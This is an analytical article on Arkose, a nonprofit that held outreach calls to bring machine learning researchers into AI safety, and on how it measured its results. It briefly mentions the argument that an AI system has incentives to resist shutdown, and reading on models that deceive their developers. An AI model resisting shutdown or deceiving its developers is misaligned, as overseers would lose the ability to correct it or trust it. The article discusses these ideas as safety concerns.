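# Arkose and professional outreach to machine learning researchers about AI safety

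## What Arkose was and whom it wanted to reach

Arkose was a small nonprofit that tried to draw experienced machine learning researchers and engineers into AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Its staff emailed people who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the main machine learning conferences, where an accepted paper is a common mark of standing. They offered one-to-one calls and pointed those who accepted to research, funding and jobs. Arkose held calls with 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025, then closed for lack of money. Nearly all the figures on its work come from Arkose or its founder, Vael Gates (they/them).

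People in AI safety call this kind of work field-building. It increases the number and skill of people in a field and leaves the research to others. In 2022 much of it served students and newcomers, who could apply to several programmes for a mentor, funding and a project. Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University with a doctorate in computational cognitive science, argued in *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2022) that the field was neglecting people with at least a PhD.

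One reason to recruit established researchers is speed, since a professor or senior engineer already knows how to run and publish experiments and has to learn only what is particular to safety. Arkose pointed out in a later funding application that professors can also take up a safety question with little or no help from the safety community, because they already have a post and choose their own research.

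They are also hard to recruit. Until recently, most academics dismissed alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares the feeling among academics to the suspicion people have of someone who wants to convert them. Unfamiliarity is another obstacle. Many of the AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. This matters for outreach because a conversation can remedy unfamiliarity much more easily than it can resolve a considered disagreement.

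### The interviews and the Field Building Hub

Arkose grew out of a research project. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Gates asked what they expected of AI, whether they thought anyone would ever build artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do), and whether they would be interested in working on alignment. Gates also presented the alignment problem and the argument that a system with almost any goal has instrumental incentives to gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help it reach the goal. Gates reported in *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023) that only 41% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment in any capacity. When Gates wrote to the interviewees some months later, about half of those who answered said the conversation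 had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

On 28 July 2022 Gates announced the AI Safety Field Building Hub, which was to support people who wanted to do field-building as existing programmes supported would-be researchers. Gates would hire contractors, mentor them, pay them at a rate of about $60,000 to $80,000 a year, and take project ideas from other organisations. One project was to train others to hold conversations like the 97 interviews. Gates called it the riskiest on the list and said they might quickly drop it, because they thought clumsy outreach could do more damage among researchers than among students.

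Most of the plan depended on the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. Gates stopped hiring within days, and the Hub closed at the start of February 2023 as the money ran out. By then it had published 72 more interview transcripts, bringing the public total to 83 of 97. It had also published a statistical analysis of the interviews and a website that took readers through common objections to the safety arguments.

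The *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* also describes the Hub's shortcomings. Gates had "basically failed" to take on projects that the community suggested, because they rarely liked a suggestion more than their own ideas and knew few people who could take over a whole project. They had also failed to mentor newcomers, because they found hiring, evaluating and training people stressful and preferred to work with a few colleagues who thought much as they did. Nobody had come out of the Hub ready to take over the interviews, which Gates, an introvert, found tiring. There was also no impact assessment. Gates thought doing one was a good idea but described themself as "too lazy to do one or figure out how", though they did publish some raw counts.

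Gates wrote that if they got new funding, they would start again with a smaller remit, no public call for projects and no mentoring. The new body would probably be called Arkose (a kind of rock), leaving the Hub's grander name free for someone else. The Hub had already tried a survey, and Gates imagined an organisation built mainly on surveys, with interviews as a possible second activity. Surveys appealed to them because one person can send a survey to thousands of researchers.

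### The pilot reading survey

The survey was meant to have researchers read the arguments for themselves and respond critically. Gates worked on it with Collin Burns and published part of the results on 28 December 2022 as *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*. They gave the survey to randomly chosen authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR 2021. It took about five hours, including three and a half for the readings, and 28 researchers finished it. Each went through the same texts and talks in a suggested order and rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. Gates then combined the three ratings into one ranking.

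| Rank | Text or talk | Place in reading order | Suggested time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" (opening posts) | 2nd | 30 min |
| 2 | Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | 6th | 45 min |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | 1st, with Russell | 30 min for both |
| 4 | John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 7th | 15 min |
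| 5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 1st, with Bowman | 30 min for both |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" | 5th | 30 min |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | 4th | 30 min |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | 3rd | 30 min |

Steinhardt, Bowman, Schulman and Russell are AI researchers who were addressing colleagues or the general public. Cotra and Carlsmith worked at a philanthropic foundation, and Gates and people already committed to AI safety thought highly of both their pieces. In written comments, respondents asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical argument, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe).

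Small differences in the ranking mean little. A commenter on the post calculated that the gap in mean liking between Steinhardt (5.7) and Gates (5.4) could easily be chance, and Gates agreed. Respondents also saw the authors' names, and Gates ran the survey, which may have helped Gates's talk reach second place. But fatigue does not explain the lowest ratings, since the two least popular pieces came third and fourth in the reading order and respondents liked several later ones better.

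Two readers of the post raised objections that apply to outreach in general. One noticed that the popular texts said less about existential risk, and worried that a gentle introduction might win people over to topics that have little to do with it. Another thought the exercise assumed the arguments were right and treated disagreement as a problem of presentation. This reader thought it would be better to find out why well-informed researchers had other priorities. Gates answered that the 97 interviews had covered those reasons, and that AI researchers and the people worried about AI risk probably had different goals to begin with.

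The pilot did poorly as recruitment. By Gates's count, 2 of the 28 researchers came out highly interested in alignment and another 6 "pretty interested", for a total of 8, or 29%. Another 2 seemed aggravated. "This ratio is not great", Gates wrote, and they wanted better numbers before going further. The sample was too small to estimate these rates precisely, so 2 aggravated researchers in 28 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 24%. But a programme that meant to write to thousands of researchers had to take the upper end of that range seriously, because anyone it annoyed would still be in the profession and could put colleagues off.

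### From changing a profession to speeding up individuals

Arkose, the organisation that followed, prioritised conversations. It began its calls in December 2023, during what it called a soft launch, and announced itself on 15 February 2024 in *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals*. It served people with machine learning experience whom it broadly called mid-career professionals: professors, PhD students, and industry researchers and engineers. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours also offered one-to-one calls, but Arkose saw itself as different because it concentrated on mid-career people who wanted to do technical safety work, and it turned away people outside the groups it served.

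The aim had also changed. In 2022 Gates wanted to shift the views of the whole profession. They reasoned that established researchers are less willing than students to change careers without substantial support around them, so large numbers would move into safety work only once it brought prestige and promotion. In early 2023 Gates still wanted a more "pro-safety" field, and also wanted to recruit particular people. In an update published on 1 August 2024, Arkose said it hoped to "expedite" skilled professionals' engagement with research on large-scale risks. It sorted those professionals into groups and set target outcomes for each.

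This aim was easier to check. A small staff can ask a few hundred people what they did after a call, but it has no practical way to tell whether its calls have changed a profession's opinion. However, the new aim did not address the obstacle Gates had once thought decisive. If researchers stay away because safety papers will not help them get tenure, a call cannot solve that problem. That obstacle may have been shrinking anyway. In the Transformer article, Saphra describes safety as a "super, super hot topic" in academia, with no shortage of students.

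### The four claims behind the calls

An organisation's theory of change describes how it expects its activities to produce the result it wants. Arkose's consists of four claims, and the calls are worth making only if all four are true.

In a funding appeal of 8 May 2025, Arkose justified its work by saying that the AI safety field lacked researchers with both strong machine learning credentials and a deep understanding of existential risk. It gave no figures, and in an earlier funding application it had acknowledged that the field might not be short of researchers at all, since many of the best jobs and grants already drew heavy competition. Arkose suggested that the shortage might instead be of highly talented people, which would still favour senior recruits. That is plausible, but a recruit who goes on to apply for a scarce job is then worth less to the field, which gains only the difference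 between that person and the next-best applicant. This problem does not apply to professors, whom Arkose named as the group it would fall back on.

The next claim is that conference papers show who could fill the gap. An accepted paper is public evidence of technical skill, and the author lists contain thousands of names. The lists are a rougher guide to seniority. Arkose especially wanted potential research leads, people who can set the direction of a project, but a typical list includes both a first-year PhD student and the head of the laboratory. A paper on another topic also doesn't show whether its author would like to change topics. But the lists do offer a way to reach people whom the safety community doesn't already know. Arkose judged that 46% of the people it reached by unsolicited email and then spoke to had known nothing about AI safety, and that a further 25% had heard only vague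 arguments. Someone already halfway into the field would probably have joined without help, so Arkose sought out people who knew little about it to increase its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened after a call and what would have happened without one.

A single conversation also has to bring a person's involvement forward. Arkose measured this as acceleration, the participant's own estimate of how much sooner the call would get them involved, and it regarded one to three months for a professor as "a great outcome". The idea that one conversation can do this is hard to reconcile with Gates's earlier belief that established researchers need a lot of support before they will change direction. Arkose supplied some of that support itself by sharing lists of grants and jobs and introducing people to others in the field. It also admitted in its funding application that the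 model might be too hard to carry out, because changing research direction in mid-career is a lot to ask of someone new to the subject. The pilot survey is weak evidence either way. Most respondents were still not really interested after hours of reading, but a call may work differently because the caller can drop an argument that is going badly.

Last, earlier involvement has to yield useful safety research, and Arkose offered the least support for this assumption. If a professor begins in October instead of the following January, the field gains three months of their work, once. If the professor would never have begun otherwise, the gain could be years of work. It could also be close to nothing, if they lose interest after one paper or put a safety label on work they were going to do anyway. Participants' estimates of their own acceleration cannot distinguish these cases. The worry about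 gentle introductions also applies here, since a researcher may become involved sincerely but choose a problem with little connection to catastrophic risk.

### Staff and the change of director

Arkose had three staff at its public launch. Gates held the calls, and Zach Thomas and Audra Zook ran operations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the work. Gates soon looked for help with the calls, and in March 2024 advertised for a call specialist to talk with professors, PhD students and people in industry. The job was a nine-month contract with a salary of $75,000 to $95,000.

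Victoria Brook took over the calls in late June 2024, after Gates had held 153 of them, and on 1 August Arkose announced her as its incoming executive director. Gates stayed on as president, an advisory role, and became Head of Community at FAR AI, another AI safety organisation. In a comment on the announcement, Gates said it had been hard to find anyone as skilled as Brook to lead this kind of outreach. Brook had worked for several small field-building groups, including AI Safety Quest and AI Safety Edinburgh, and before that in medicine and neuroscience. Maris Sala, who had helped set up safety training programmes, later ran operations.

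Neither director came from machine learning research, although respondents to the pilot survey had asked to hear from AI researchers. Arkose partly made up for this with expert advisers, whom it could introduce to participants after a call. The handover also tested whether someone without a postdoctoral position could hold these conversations well, given training and the backing of a respectable organisation, a question Gates had raised when announcing the Hub in 2022.

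## How Arkose found, contacted and advised researchers

Only a few people did all of Arkose's outreach, so at each step, from choosing whom to contact to following up after a call, they had to balance the number of researchers they could reach against the attention they could give each one.

### Choosing whom to contact

Arkose kept a database of people with papers at the main machine learning conferences and filtered it for those most likely to benefit from a call. In late 2023 the staff ranked these leads by how likely they thought each was to take an interest in AI safety, and they worked down the list over the following months.

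Gates had already done some of the groundwork for such a ranking in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, which used the 97 interviews of 2022 to examine which researchers found the arguments about AI risk valid. Those who did tended to work at higher-ranked universities and to have a higher h-index, a measure of how many papers a researcher has published and how often others cite them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, tended to be more sympathetic. Gates planned to approach more of them and fewer people in computer vision and optimisation, but warned that the data on subfields were chaotic and that nobody should trust them. Neither age nor whether a researcher worked at a university or a company made much difference.

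However, neither a researcher's sympathy for the arguments nor their forecast of when artificial general intelligence would arrive predicted whether the interview had any effect months later. A filter could therefore find people likely to agree with the caller, but not people on whom a call would have a lasting effect. Gates saw faint signs that these two groups differed. Interviewees who had already heard of AI safety were more sympathetic, but the conversation may have had a more lasting effect on those who had not.

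Contacting researchers in order of likely interest brings in replies early, when a new organisation needs calls to learn from, but it leaves those less likely to be interested for later.

### The email and the response

Arkose invited 200 to 500 people a week, and 2.3% of those it contacted responded. Arkose told a commenter on its 2025 funding appeal that the invitation email was "only very coarsely personalised", for example according to whether the recipient worked in academia or industry. It tailored its approach to each person later, on the call. Sending nearly identical emails saved a lot of labour, since ten minutes of research on each of 500 recipients would take more than 80 hours a week. But more personal emails might have brought more replies, and anyone who copies the method could test this by sending tailored and standard versions to a few hundred people each.

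A response rate of 2.3% is low but not surprising. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of NeurIPS and ICML authors had answered the emails for the 2022 interviews, although those emails offered money and did not mention AI safety. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group's large 2023 survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 15%, while one by O'Donovan and colleagues had a rate of 4%. Arkose asked recipients for half an hour of their time and offered free advice on a subject that many of them had never considered.

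The rate also fell after Brook took over from Gates, from 2.9% to 1.7%, according to Arkose's earlier funding application. Arkose attributed this mainly to two changes. Staff had reached the part of the ranking where they were less sure of people's interest, and Brook worked on British time, so researchers in the United States could book calls only in their morning. The 2024 advert for a call specialist had strongly preferred someone who could work American hours. The change of sender may have mattered too, since Gates, unlike Brook, had held a research post at Stanford. All three changes came at about the same time, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

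The table shows how much mailing Arkose would have needed to do to get the 179 calls it attributed to direct outreach, if every response had led to a call.

| Response rate | Emails needed for 179 calls | Weeks at 500 emails a week | Weeks at 200 emails a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% (before the change of director) | 6,200 | 12 | 31 |
| 2.3% (overall) | 7,800 | 16 | 39 |
| 1.7% (after the change) | 10,500 | 21 | 53 |

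At the overall rate, then, Arkose needed only 16 to 39 weeks of mailing, but it held calls for about 18 months, or 78 weeks. If it had sent 200 to 500 emails in each of those weeks, it would have received roughly 360 to 900 responses, at least twice the number of calls that came from the emails. Either many people replied but never had a call, or Arkose sent emails at that pace for only part of the period.

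The published figures do not define "response". Arkose's point about time zones makes most sense if a response meant a booking, which would suggest that the mailing was intermittent. Anyone planning a similar programme needs to know how many replies lead to calls. If half of them don't, an easier booking process could add many calls, but if nearly all of them do, the programme needs a better email or more researchers to contact. A successor should count emails, replies, bookings and completed calls separately.

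The caller's time was probably not the main limit. Arkose spoke to 311 people in those 78 weeks, or about four a week, whereas the job in its 2024 advert, *AI Safety Call Specialist*, involved several calls a day. Arkose said its two bottlenecks to growth were finding the right call specialist and finding new leads. It tried approaching cybersecurity professionals and considered approaching astrophysicists, who often have experience with machine learning and very large datasets. It also considered running a stall or an event at machine learning conferences and advertising through university computer science departments.

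### Referrals and applications

The rest of the calls were with people who had applied through the website or been referred. Many came from MATS, a training and mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, or from 80,000 Hours. These people were generally more familiar with AI safety and had usually identified themselves as needing help.

Arkose tried to get more referrals, which take little effort and bring in motivated people. But anyone whom MATS refers has already found the field of AI safety, and Arkose concluded that much of its counterfactual effect came from direct outreach.

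Even so, direct outreach accounted for a shrinking share of calls. The share was 66% of the 223 calls made by the time of the earlier application, 62% in the May 2025 appeal, and 58% (179 of 311) in the closing account of June 2025. By these figures, only about 32 of the last 88 calls came from direct outreach, which fits with the falling response rate. By the end, Arkose was mostly talking to people who had come to it by other routes.

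After each call, Arkose estimated how much the person had known about AI safety beforehand. If these estimates are applied to all 179 direct-outreach calls, about 82 people had known nothing about AI safety and 45 had heard only vague arguments. The remaining 50 or so had known more, so direct outreach did not reach only outsiders. These estimates are a caller's impressions, and a short question on the booking form would have been more reliable.

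The people Arkose spoke to were not very varied geographically. Arkose had location data for 56% of its calls, mostly those from direct outreach. Of the calls with location data, 90% were with people in the United States, the United Kingdom or Europe. Arkose counted 17 calls elsewhere, including in China, Korea and Singapore. It had not made location a priority and warned that the numbers might contain errors.

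### What happened on a call

Calls lasted 37 minutes on average, ranging from 10 to 79, and 96% of people had only one. According to Arkose, the conversation had five main parts. The caller introduced catastrophic and existential risks from AI, then discussed research directions and related them to the person's own expertise. They went through specific opportunities that might suit the person, such as jobs, funding and training. The caller also gave feedback on any plans the person already had for getting involved, and offered an introduction to an expert where it seemed useful.

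Arkose had a lot to cover in a 37-minute call. Gates's interviews in 2022 had lasted 40 to 60 minutes and focused only on the risks. To leave time for research and funding, Arkose could give newcomers only an outline of the argument, so much of the detail had to come from the reading and introductions afterwards.

Arkose defended holding only one call with each researcher as a way to combine volume with quality. It did not want to grow rapidly, because the population of researchers was small and a poor call could make AI safety look "junior or inexpert" to experienced people. A second call for everyone would have doubled the caller's work, but the caller seems to have had some time to spare, and new names were becoming harder to find. A second conversation with a promising professor may therefore have been a better use of an hour than trying to recruit another stranger.

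The content of a call depended on how much the person already knew. Callers first explained to newcomers why anyone might worry about large-scale risks, then moved to technical work close to the newcomers' own. Arkose found that offering "career coaching" often did not suit academics, who already had careers. It was more useful to stress the good the work might do and its "simple legitimacy", meaning that AI safety was a serious field whose papers could appear at top conferences and whose research funders would pay for. The field had also become broad enough that callers could often find some overlap with the person's current research. Callers often mentioned open grants to professors.

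Gates's interviews support this approach. When asked whether they would work on alignment, many researchers seemed to consider whether they had room for an alignment project related to their existing research. Gates concluded that outreach had to offer concrete problems close to a person's current work, so that they could add one project without changing careers. The drawback is that a researcher can accept every part of this pitch, from the publications to the grants, without being persuaded that the risks are serious.

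People who were already persuaded wanted to know which organisations were hiring, what those organisations looked for and what to do next. Arkose saw its detailed knowledge of employers' needs as its main contribution. Testimonials on its website describe this kind of help. Brad Knox, a research associate professor of computer science, had already realised that his research vision was close to that of the alignment community. Over a few calls and emails, Gates gave him an initial overview of the field and helped him find his way around it. Hannes Whittingham, a machine learning scientist, was planning to move into AI safety and came away with concrete steps to take. Arkose chose these testimonials, and several come from people who already wanted to enter the field, so they are better evidence of how useful its advice was than of how well it introduced newcomers to the field.

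Callers did not have to be researchers. In its 2024 advert, Arkose asked for someone who could skim the abstracts of safety papers and explain the main ideas to technical people. Ideally, candidates would arrive at the interview able to define scalable oversight in one sentence (it is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or expensive for people to check directly). They would also know Arkose's resources page well enough to direct a researcher to the right part during a call. Applicants role-played calls with Gates, who acted as an AI professional, and successful candidates could expect a two-day paid trial. Arkose later said that technical understanding of the safety literature was key to a good call and that people who had it were in high demand.

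### Goals and introductions

After the call, participants could set themselves goals, and Arkose would check in with them about their progress. Arkose counted 114 people who did so, more than a third of everyone it spoke to. It also offered support by email, which at the public launch it had promised for six months as needed. Check-ins take little effort, and they help with an obvious weakness of a single call: a busy researcher might finish it intending to act and then forget. But the count only shows how many people were willing to set goals at the end of a friendly conversation, not how many met them.

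Arkose also kept a list of AI safety experts, with 41 people on it by the end, and introduced participants to experts whose research interests and career situations matched theirs. An expert could discuss a particular project or go further into the technical literature than the caller.

By the time of its earlier funding application, Arkose had feedback from 14 people, collected six weeks after it introduced them to an expert. Nine had spoken to the expert, and six of them called the connection "valuable" and three "extremely valuable". Of the nine experts who gave feedback after such a conversation, seven were positive. The numbers are tiny, but five of the 14 introductions had not led to a conversation after six weeks, even among people willing to answer a feedback form. Booking the meeting for both sides might work better than sending an introductory email.

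### The opportunities page and the database

The website served both the people Arkose had spoken to and those who never replied. Arkose's *Opportunities* (2025) listed jobs, grants, computing resources, fellowships and workshops. The funding ranged from doctoral fellowships to government research programmes, and one residency paid experienced professionals $100,000 to $300,000 for a year of self-directed work. Arkose recommended skimming some safety papers before applying, because most of these employers and funders were concerned with keeping very capable AI systems under human control and would expect applicants to know their point of view.

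Arkose also maintained a database of AI safety researchers, adapted from an older one by Sören Mindermann. Users could filter it by institution and role and see which professors were looking for PhD students or postdoctoral researchers. Resources like these go out of date quickly, since many calls for proposals stay open for only a few months. When Arkose closed, it expected to keep the pages online but update them less often.

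### The reading list

Arkose's recommended reading shows how it wanted newcomers to see the field. Its *AI Safety Papers* page lists about twenty works, mostly technical papers, in six groups. Arkose says experts on its "Strategic Advisory Panel" helped choose them, but the page does not name the panel's members. The first group contains overviews of the risks, including a survey of catastrophic risks. The other groups cover, in order, tests for dangerous capabilities, interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), robustness to attack, scalable oversight, and models that deceive their developers.

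In this order, a machine learning researcher reads about several established kinds of research before reaching the idea that may sound most like science fiction. The short introductions to each group prepare readers for it. The one on robustness begins with adversarial attacks, inputs designed to make a model fail, which many machine learning researchers would recognise. A few lines later, Arkose adds that "models themselves may even become deceptive". Readers have met the idea more than once before they reach the last group, whose papers include experiments on existing models.

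The texts Arkose chose also fit the results of the pilot survey. Its blog posts include Steinhardt's posts and Bowman's essay, which had ranked first and third, but not the pieces by Cotra and Carlsmith, which had ranked at the bottom. Gates wrote in the comments on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* that they often recommended Bowman's essay first. Gates had also especially wanted to test "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", a paper for a machine learning audience, but its revised version probably came too late for the survey. It is now first on Arkose's list.

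But several commenters on the survey pointed out that researchers could like a text without changing their minds. One suspected that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts, which barely mention alignment, and carry on as before. Another argued that uncontroversial ideas could start people thinking and make them more receptive to the stronger claims months later. This reasoning alarmed a third, because anyone can choose arguments for their persuasiveness, whether or not the conclusion is true. Arkose's list is less open to that objection than Steinhardt's posts would be alone. Arkose's heading for the list describes it as an introduction to large-scale risks from advanced AI, and the list starts with the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe.

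## How Arkose measured its results and what the figures show

Arkose sent participants a feedback form straight after the call (the immediate form) and a shorter one six months later (the six-month form). Nearly all its published results come from the immediate form, whose main question was how much people thought the call would change their involvement in AI safety work.

### Results of the immediate form

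Arkose published its first results in August 2024, when it had held 161 calls and 86 people had responded. Of those 86, 79% said the call had accelerated their work on AI safety. Most respondents (61.6%) expected a small gain of up to three months, and 13.9% expected a gain of three to twelve months. Another 3.5%, or three people, reported a "significant trajectory change" that they could not estimate in months. The overall share changed little in later accounts.

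| Account | Calls held | Share who answered | Share of answers reporting acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 161 | 53% (86 people) | 79% |
| Earlier funding application | 223 | 52% (115 people) | 77% |
| May 2025 appeal | nearly 300 | 52% | 79% |
| June 2025 closing account | 311 | 52% | 78% |

Each account includes the answers from the ones before it, so the share reporting acceleration could have stayed fairly steady even if newer calls were going worse. Subtracting the first account from the last leaves about 76 people who answered between August 2024 and June 2025. About 58 of them, or 76%, reported acceleration, which suggests that newer calls were not going worse.

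The change of caller made little visible difference either. In its funding application, Arkose reported acceleration among 79% of those who answered after a call with Gates and 76% of the 38 who answered after a call with Brook. Gates also reviewed some of Brook's calls and was enthusiastic about them. These results are encouraging for handing such calls to a new person, but 38 answers are too few to rule out a real decline. They are consistent with a rate anywhere from 19 points below Gates's to 13 points above it.

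Arkose's written figures give less detail about the fifth of respondents who did not report acceleration, and do not separate those who expected no change from those the call had put off. Arkose believed that calls participants found "actively unhelpful" were rare, and it offered to share examples on request. A count of such calls would have been more useful, though a count from the form would probably have been too low, since someone who resented the call had little reason to fill in a survey about it.

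### A forecast made after the call

Participants predicted on the form what the call would change, before they had time to act on it. Arkose's summaries report these predictions in the past tense ("accelerated"), so readers can easily mistake them for a record of what participants did.

To answer, a participant had to guess when they would now get involved and when they would have done so without the call. The second guess is especially hard for a newcomer. A professor who had never heard of AI safety before the call had no earlier plan to compare with the new one, and might never have become involved without the call. Someone already planning a career change could answer more easily, but Arkose was less interested in reaching that person.

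The timing probably made the answers more favourable too. Participants had just received free advice from a friendly person whose organisation was now asking whether it had helped, and they had not yet gone back to their deadlines. They usually had only an intention to act, and even firmer plans can fall through. High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people move into work that does more good, said in its summary of 2025 that it had removed a small number of career transitions from its earlier totals because they had not happened.

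### The people who did not answer

The closing account of June 2025 reports that Arkose spoke to 311 people and that 78% of "those professionals" said the call had accelerated their involvement. A footnote explains that the percentage applies only to the 52% who gave feedback, so about 126 people said this, or 41% of all participants, rather than the roughly 243 that the main text implies.

Arkose did not publish a range for the true share, but its figures are enough to calculate one. If none of the people who skipped the form had sped up their involvement, the share would be 41%. If all of them had, it would be 89%. Neither extreme is likely. If they were half as likely as the others to have sped up their involvement, the share would be 59%. That seems a more sensible estimate than 78%, because people who get little from a conversation are less inclined to write about it. But some of the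 half who skipped the form may have just been busy, and the busiest may have been the senior researchers Arkose most wanted to reach.

Collecting more answers in the same way would not have reduced the uncertainty much. With about 162 answers, random variation adds or subtracts only about 6 percentage points, whereas non-response leaves a range of 48 points. A small programme can narrow that range cheaply by randomly choosing 30 of the people who did not answer and following up until they reply. If all 30 replied, the uncertainty due to non-response would shrink to about 17 points.

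### How much time the calls saved

The share of people who report acceleration does not distinguish between one week and one year. The August 2024 answers give a rough idea of the effect's size, although Arkose did not calculate this itself. The table uses the lowest, middle or highest value in the range each person chose, and counts everyone who reported no acceleration as zero.

| Answer | People | Months gained, lowest | Months gained, midpoint | Months gained, highest |
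|---|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 3 months | 53 | 0 | 79.5 | 159 |
| 3 to 12 months | 12 | 36 | 90 | 144 |
| Significant trajectory change | 3 | left out | left out | left out |
| Total | 86 | 36 | 169.5 | 303 |
| Average per answer | | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

If each answer is counted at the midpoint of its range, the people who answered expected to gain about two months on average. If the calls did nothing for the 75 people who did not answer, the average over all 161 calls is about one month. The lowest column is probably too pessimistic, because Arkose later reported that the most common answer was one to three months, which 42 of 115 people gave.

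The gains were also concentrated, with twelve people accounting for more than half of the midpoint total. If each of the three people with a changed trajectory would never have worked on AI safety without the call and now does so for five years, together they would add 180 months, more than the other 83 people combined. If all three lost interest, they would add nothing. The programme's value may therefore depend on what happened to a few people, which Arkose could have learned by staying in touch with them. Changed trajectories were rare, and the total was still three when the number of answers had risen from 86 to 115.

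### What participants did afterwards

The six-month form could show whether people had acted on their intentions. When Arkose applied for funding, it had 12 replies. Five people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they said they would not otherwise have done. Those three are the most direct published evidence that Arkose's calls led to new research. But 3 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 57%. Arkose did not say how many people it had sent the form to, and those with something to report were probably the most likely to reply.

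Arkose presented later results from this form as charts and gave no numbers in the text. In May 2025 it wrote that the form showed professionals taking "a variety of concrete actions", which could range from reading a paper to changing jobs.

When a reader of the closing announcement asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes and published research, Arkose replied that its caution about data privacy made it hard to share specific successes. Privacy is a good reason not to name a professor who is considering a change of direction, but a weaker reason not to publish totals, such as the number of participants who had submitted a safety paper or won a grant. Arkose offered to send interested people a more detailed analysis, including summaries of calls with particularly high or low impact, so funders may have seen better evidence than the public did.

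The testimonials Arkose selected for its website cannot replace totals. In one, Christian Schroeder de Witt, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Oxford who was already working on AI safety, wrote that Gates's help had "significantly accelerated" the research.

### The follow-up of the 2022 interviews

Gates had already followed up an earlier set of conversations more successfully. On 29 July 2022, five to six months after the 97 interviews that preceded Arkose, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and later sent a reminder. According to the *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, 82 replied. In answer to two yes-or-no questions, 42 people (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new actions in their work.

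Non-response matters far less here. If all 15 interviewees who were not emailed or did not reply would have said no, the share of the full 97 who took a new action would be 12%, and if all 15 would have said yes, it would be 28%. More than three times as many people reported a lasting effect on their beliefs as reported a new action, so a change of mind often did not lead to a change in work.

Comparing this 15% with Arkose's 78% does not show that Arkose's calls worked much better, or that most of its participants failed to do what they intended. Gates asked the interviewees what they had done over several months, while Arkose asked participants what they expected to do. The interviewees had accepted an offer of money to discuss AI in general, whereas Arkose's participants had accepted or requested advice about AI safety, and many came through referrals. The conversations also had different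 purposes, because Arkose offered jobs, grants and introductions that the interviews did not.

Both of Gates's questions were also broad. Someone who became less worried about AI could truthfully report a lasting effect on their beliefs, and a "new action" could be small. Still, the follow-up is the best available evidence of how a single conversation affects a researcher who did not ask for advice, and it suggests that a successor should plan for only a minority of researchers to act.

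### Which parts of the theory of change the figures test

The surveys mainly address one of the four claims behind Arkose's work, that a single conversation can bring someone's involvement forward. They offer some support, because at least 126 people thought this was true of them. They do not show whether the field is short of experienced researchers. They also don't show whether conference papers are a good way to find suitable people, because Arkose did not publish separate acceleration figures for people it had emailed and people who had come by referral. Comparing the two groups would have needed no new data and would have tested Arkose's belief that direct outreach produced much of its counterfactual effect.

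Almost no evidence supports the claim that earlier involvement leads to useful research. Three people reported new research, but nobody has published an assessment of its quality or its relevance to catastrophic risk. The five job applications are even harder to interpret, since some may have failed and others may only have displaced an equally good candidate.

### How other programmes measure their results

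Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of Arkose. One commenter on its closing announcement wrote that the data they had seen suggested Arkose was doing a good job, but did not say what the data were.

Weak evidence of this kind is common in the field. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters examined what 17 programmes had published about their results. None had a comparison group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Arkose was not among the 17, but it published its response rate of 52%, slightly higher than the 46% for an alumni survey by MATS.

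MATS uses a measure similar to Arkose's. In a reply to the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS said its main goal was to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. He cited an earlier survey in which 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These answers are still self-reported, but they concern a specific event with a date, which is easier to check than "involvement". Thomas-Walters was more struck by MATS's finding that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People with that much motivation might well have entered the field anyway, so a programme can select them and then take credit for their careers. Arkose's direct outreach was less exposed to this problem because so many of the people it reached had known little about AI safety.

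The most similar large advising service, 80,000 Hours, held 1,317 calls in 2024 and reported an average usefulness rating of 6.03 out of 7. From 2020 to 2024, the yearly average stayed between 5.88 and 6.03 while the number of calls more than quadrupled. Such a stable score is reassuring about quality, but it does little to help an organisation decide what to change.

80,000 Hours measures its other services by asking employers. For its *Half-year update* on late 2025, it surveyed 91 organisations about its job board and learned of around 181 new placements. Its headhunting team counts the people hired from its list who had not applied and whom the organisation was not otherwise considering. This count helps show whether the employer would have found the person anyway, which participants cannot judge well. With participants' permission, a programme like Arkose could ask the same question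 of the laboratories and funders to which it sends them.

### What a stronger evaluation would need

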